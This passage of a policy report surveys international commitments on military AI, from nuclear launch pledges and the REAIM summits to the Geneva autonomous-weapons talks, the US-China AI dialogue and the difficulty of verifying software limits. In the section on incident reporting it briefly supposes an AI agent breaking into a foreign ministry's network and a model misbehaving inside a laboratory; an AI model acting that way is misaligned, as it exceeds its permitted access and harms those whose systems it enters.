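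Pakistan has gone further than China, at least formally. It reportedly endorsed the 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action, which repeats the wording on informing and executing. Neither India nor Israel seems to have made a specific pledge about AI. India's doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

North Korea's position is the most troubling because a law it passed in 2022 conflicts with the pledges. Under the law, its forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command and control system. This probably refers to orders given to officers in advance, since there is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine that could launch by itself.

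Leaders can easily promise not to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because they have their own reasons to keep that power. Promises to limit AI's role in warning and advice would restrict things that armed forces want to do, and fewer nuclear states have made them. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

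### Conventional force: fewer limits and fewer signatures

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The first version included a sentence on human control in informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version of November 2023 omitted it. By the end of that month, 51 states had endorsed the final version.

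States that endorse the Declaration agree to review the legality of their systems, test them, train users to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command. This does not require a human to approve each strike, because a commander who launches a drone that selects its own targets is still part of a chain of command. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) describes the Declaration and the summit documents as voluntary principles without enforcement.

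The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. Sixty-one states endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Ukraine, according to the Carnegie Council (2024). China did not, although it had endorsed the first summit's more general call to action. A speaker on the Just Security podcast said that about 30 governments at the summit had declined to endorse the Blueprint, and that Russia and Israel had not endorsed it either. Israel had not endorsed the Political Declaration either, though it was one of the few states already using such tools in a war.

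The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, was less successful. On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a document with 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed, but China and the United States did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over such limits.

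The fall from 61 signatures to 35 is a bad sign, though the documents differ and states sometimes sign later. The loss of American support matters more than the lower total, because the United States started the Political Declaration and backed the Blueprint.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The only long-running negotiations that might produce binding limits take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. The group's working definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven does, falls outside it if a person approves each strike, however quickly.

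The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus.

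The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The decision is some progress, because the experts previously had only to draft elements of an instrument. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all others.

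States that want a treaty can also pursue one through the General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament and decides by majority. In October 2026, 163 states on the committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without these three might still make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but it would do little in a crisis between them.

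### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under Trump in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. A few days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. As quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". Neither text defines an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a military drone that crosses a border.

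Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the dialogue, said on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. No account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it is uncertain whether it took place on time. There is also no public sign yet that the incident channel is operating.

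Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. If this is right, the two presidents have gone well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

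The evidence for such a broad agreement is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", which could refer equally to chatbots or missiles.

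Bessent's sentence also cannot be taken literally. If people had to take part in *any* military decision, warships could no longer fire automatically at incoming missiles, and neither country has announced that it will stop doing this. His remark about major operations is more realistic. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US government has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needs approval, one decision could cover the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran.

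### Is the decision to start a war a blind spot?

Erskine and Miller argue that international limits on AI in decisions to start a war "have rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". They give several reasons. Diplomats concentrate on weapons, and a program that summarises intelligence for a cabinet does not look like a weapon. The same program may also have civilian uses. Governments deliberate about war in secret and are reluctant to accept rules on how they do it. Many governments also still consider the danger speculative.

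The texts mostly support the claim.

| Commitment | What it covers | Does it limit AI in the decision to start a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-power statement and US policy (2022) | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | Only if the war starts with nuclear weapons |
| Biden–Xi agreement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Only the final decision, and only for nuclear weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI in general | No specific limit |
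| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | Military AI in general, with a passage on nuclear decisions | Names the risk but sets a limit only for nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | No, it asks for views |
| CCW mandate (2026) | Autonomous weapons | Not if the AI only advises |
| Trump–Xi understanding (2026), in Bessent's account | "Any military decisions" | Yes, if taken literally, but no text is public |

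Governments named miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict as risks of military AI in the Seoul Blueprint, which also refers to the UN Charter. Erskine and Miller consider this a promising step. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which only Russia and North Korea voted against, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. One submission, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, makes policy recommendations on the use of AI in decisions to resort to force. But states are not negotiating a rule on this at the UN.

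According to the State Department's explanation of the Political Declaration, military AI includes decision-support systems for defence leaders "at all levels" as well as weapons systems. Erskine and Miller also read the Declaration too narrowly when they write that it treats military AI entirely as weapons systems. The Declaration's measures on testing and training would apply to a program that advises a defence minister on whether to attack, but it has no rule on how far the minister may rely on that program.

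The claim also fits the first of the two routes to war, automatic responses, much better than the second, decision support for political leaders. An underwater vehicle that defends itself automatically is an autonomous weapon whether or not a war has begun, so a CCW instrument could restrict it. An automatic reply to a cyberattack would probably fall outside such an instrument, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. Decision support for political leaders has no specific limit outside the nuclear field.

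States could base a rule for that second route on the word "informing" in the nuclear pledges. They could promise, for example, that no leader will decide to use force on a machine's assessment unless a person has checked the evidence behind it. To exercise real judgement, that person would need conditions such as enough time and an independent source. Other governments could not see whether a state had met these conditions.

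### Why software limits are hard to verify

Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American inspectors could visit a Russian base and count the warheads on a missile. Each side was allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A missile that carried four warheads during the visit could later carry six, but adding warheads to many missiles takes time and satellites might detect it.

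Inspectors who wanted to check that a drone needs human approval would have to examine its software. They could record a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so a matching hash a year later would show that the file was the same. But it would not show what the program does in every situation, or that the drone still runs this file in wartime, since an update can replace it overnight. A careful inspection would also reveal how the weapon finds its targets, which its owner wants to keep secret.

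Procedures are even harder to inspect. A state could show visitors a headquarters where two officers spend ten minutes on every recommendation, then allow only 18 seconds per recommendation once war begins. Tamper-resistant logs of who approved what, and when, could reveal the change afterwards, but not whether the officers had thought about the target. No government at war would share these logs with its enemy.

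A promise that rivals cannot check may still have some effect at home. A military lawyer can cite it when a colleague proposes to remove an approval step, and a parliamentary committee with access to secret files can ask whether the armed forces have kept it. But the promise will do little to reassure a rival that already expects cheating.

### What the other side could check

Hotlines, notifications and test exchanges promise much less than human control, but each side can observe at least part of what the other does.

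A *hotline* is the easiest commitment to check, because each side knows whether the other answers. Operators of the Washington–Moscow link, set up in 1963, test it every hour. But a hotline may go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis begins.

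Their armed forces have begun to rebuild that habit. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times, and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. These talks are separate from the AI dialogue, which the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier lead. If an autonomous vessel rammed a destroyer, the incident could fall under both, so it would help if the two governments agreed in advance which channel to use.

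*Incident notification* can be partly checked, because the other side sometimes discovers incidents itself. Suppose State A hides five serious incidents in a year, and State B has a 30 per cent chance of discovering each one independently. The chance that B finds at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, so A risks being caught if it regularly hides incidents. This check works for intrusions into B's networks or accidents at sea, but B's chance of noticing is close to zero if a model misbehaves inside A's own laboratories.

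A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Neither does the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network, the White House might learn of it from Beijing. A legal duty to report would be a useful first step, and each country could introduce one without waiting for the other.

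*Test exchanges* can also produce results that the other side can reproduce. Many leading Chinese models are openly available, so American testers can run them without Beijing's permission, and Chinese testers can query the public versions of American models. Both sides could run the same models through the same simulated crisis, with and without a deadline, and compare the results. But Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which could mean sharing methods without results. Even shared results would apply only to the versions tested, and a military may use a version it never shows to anyone abroad, with different training, instructions and safeguards.
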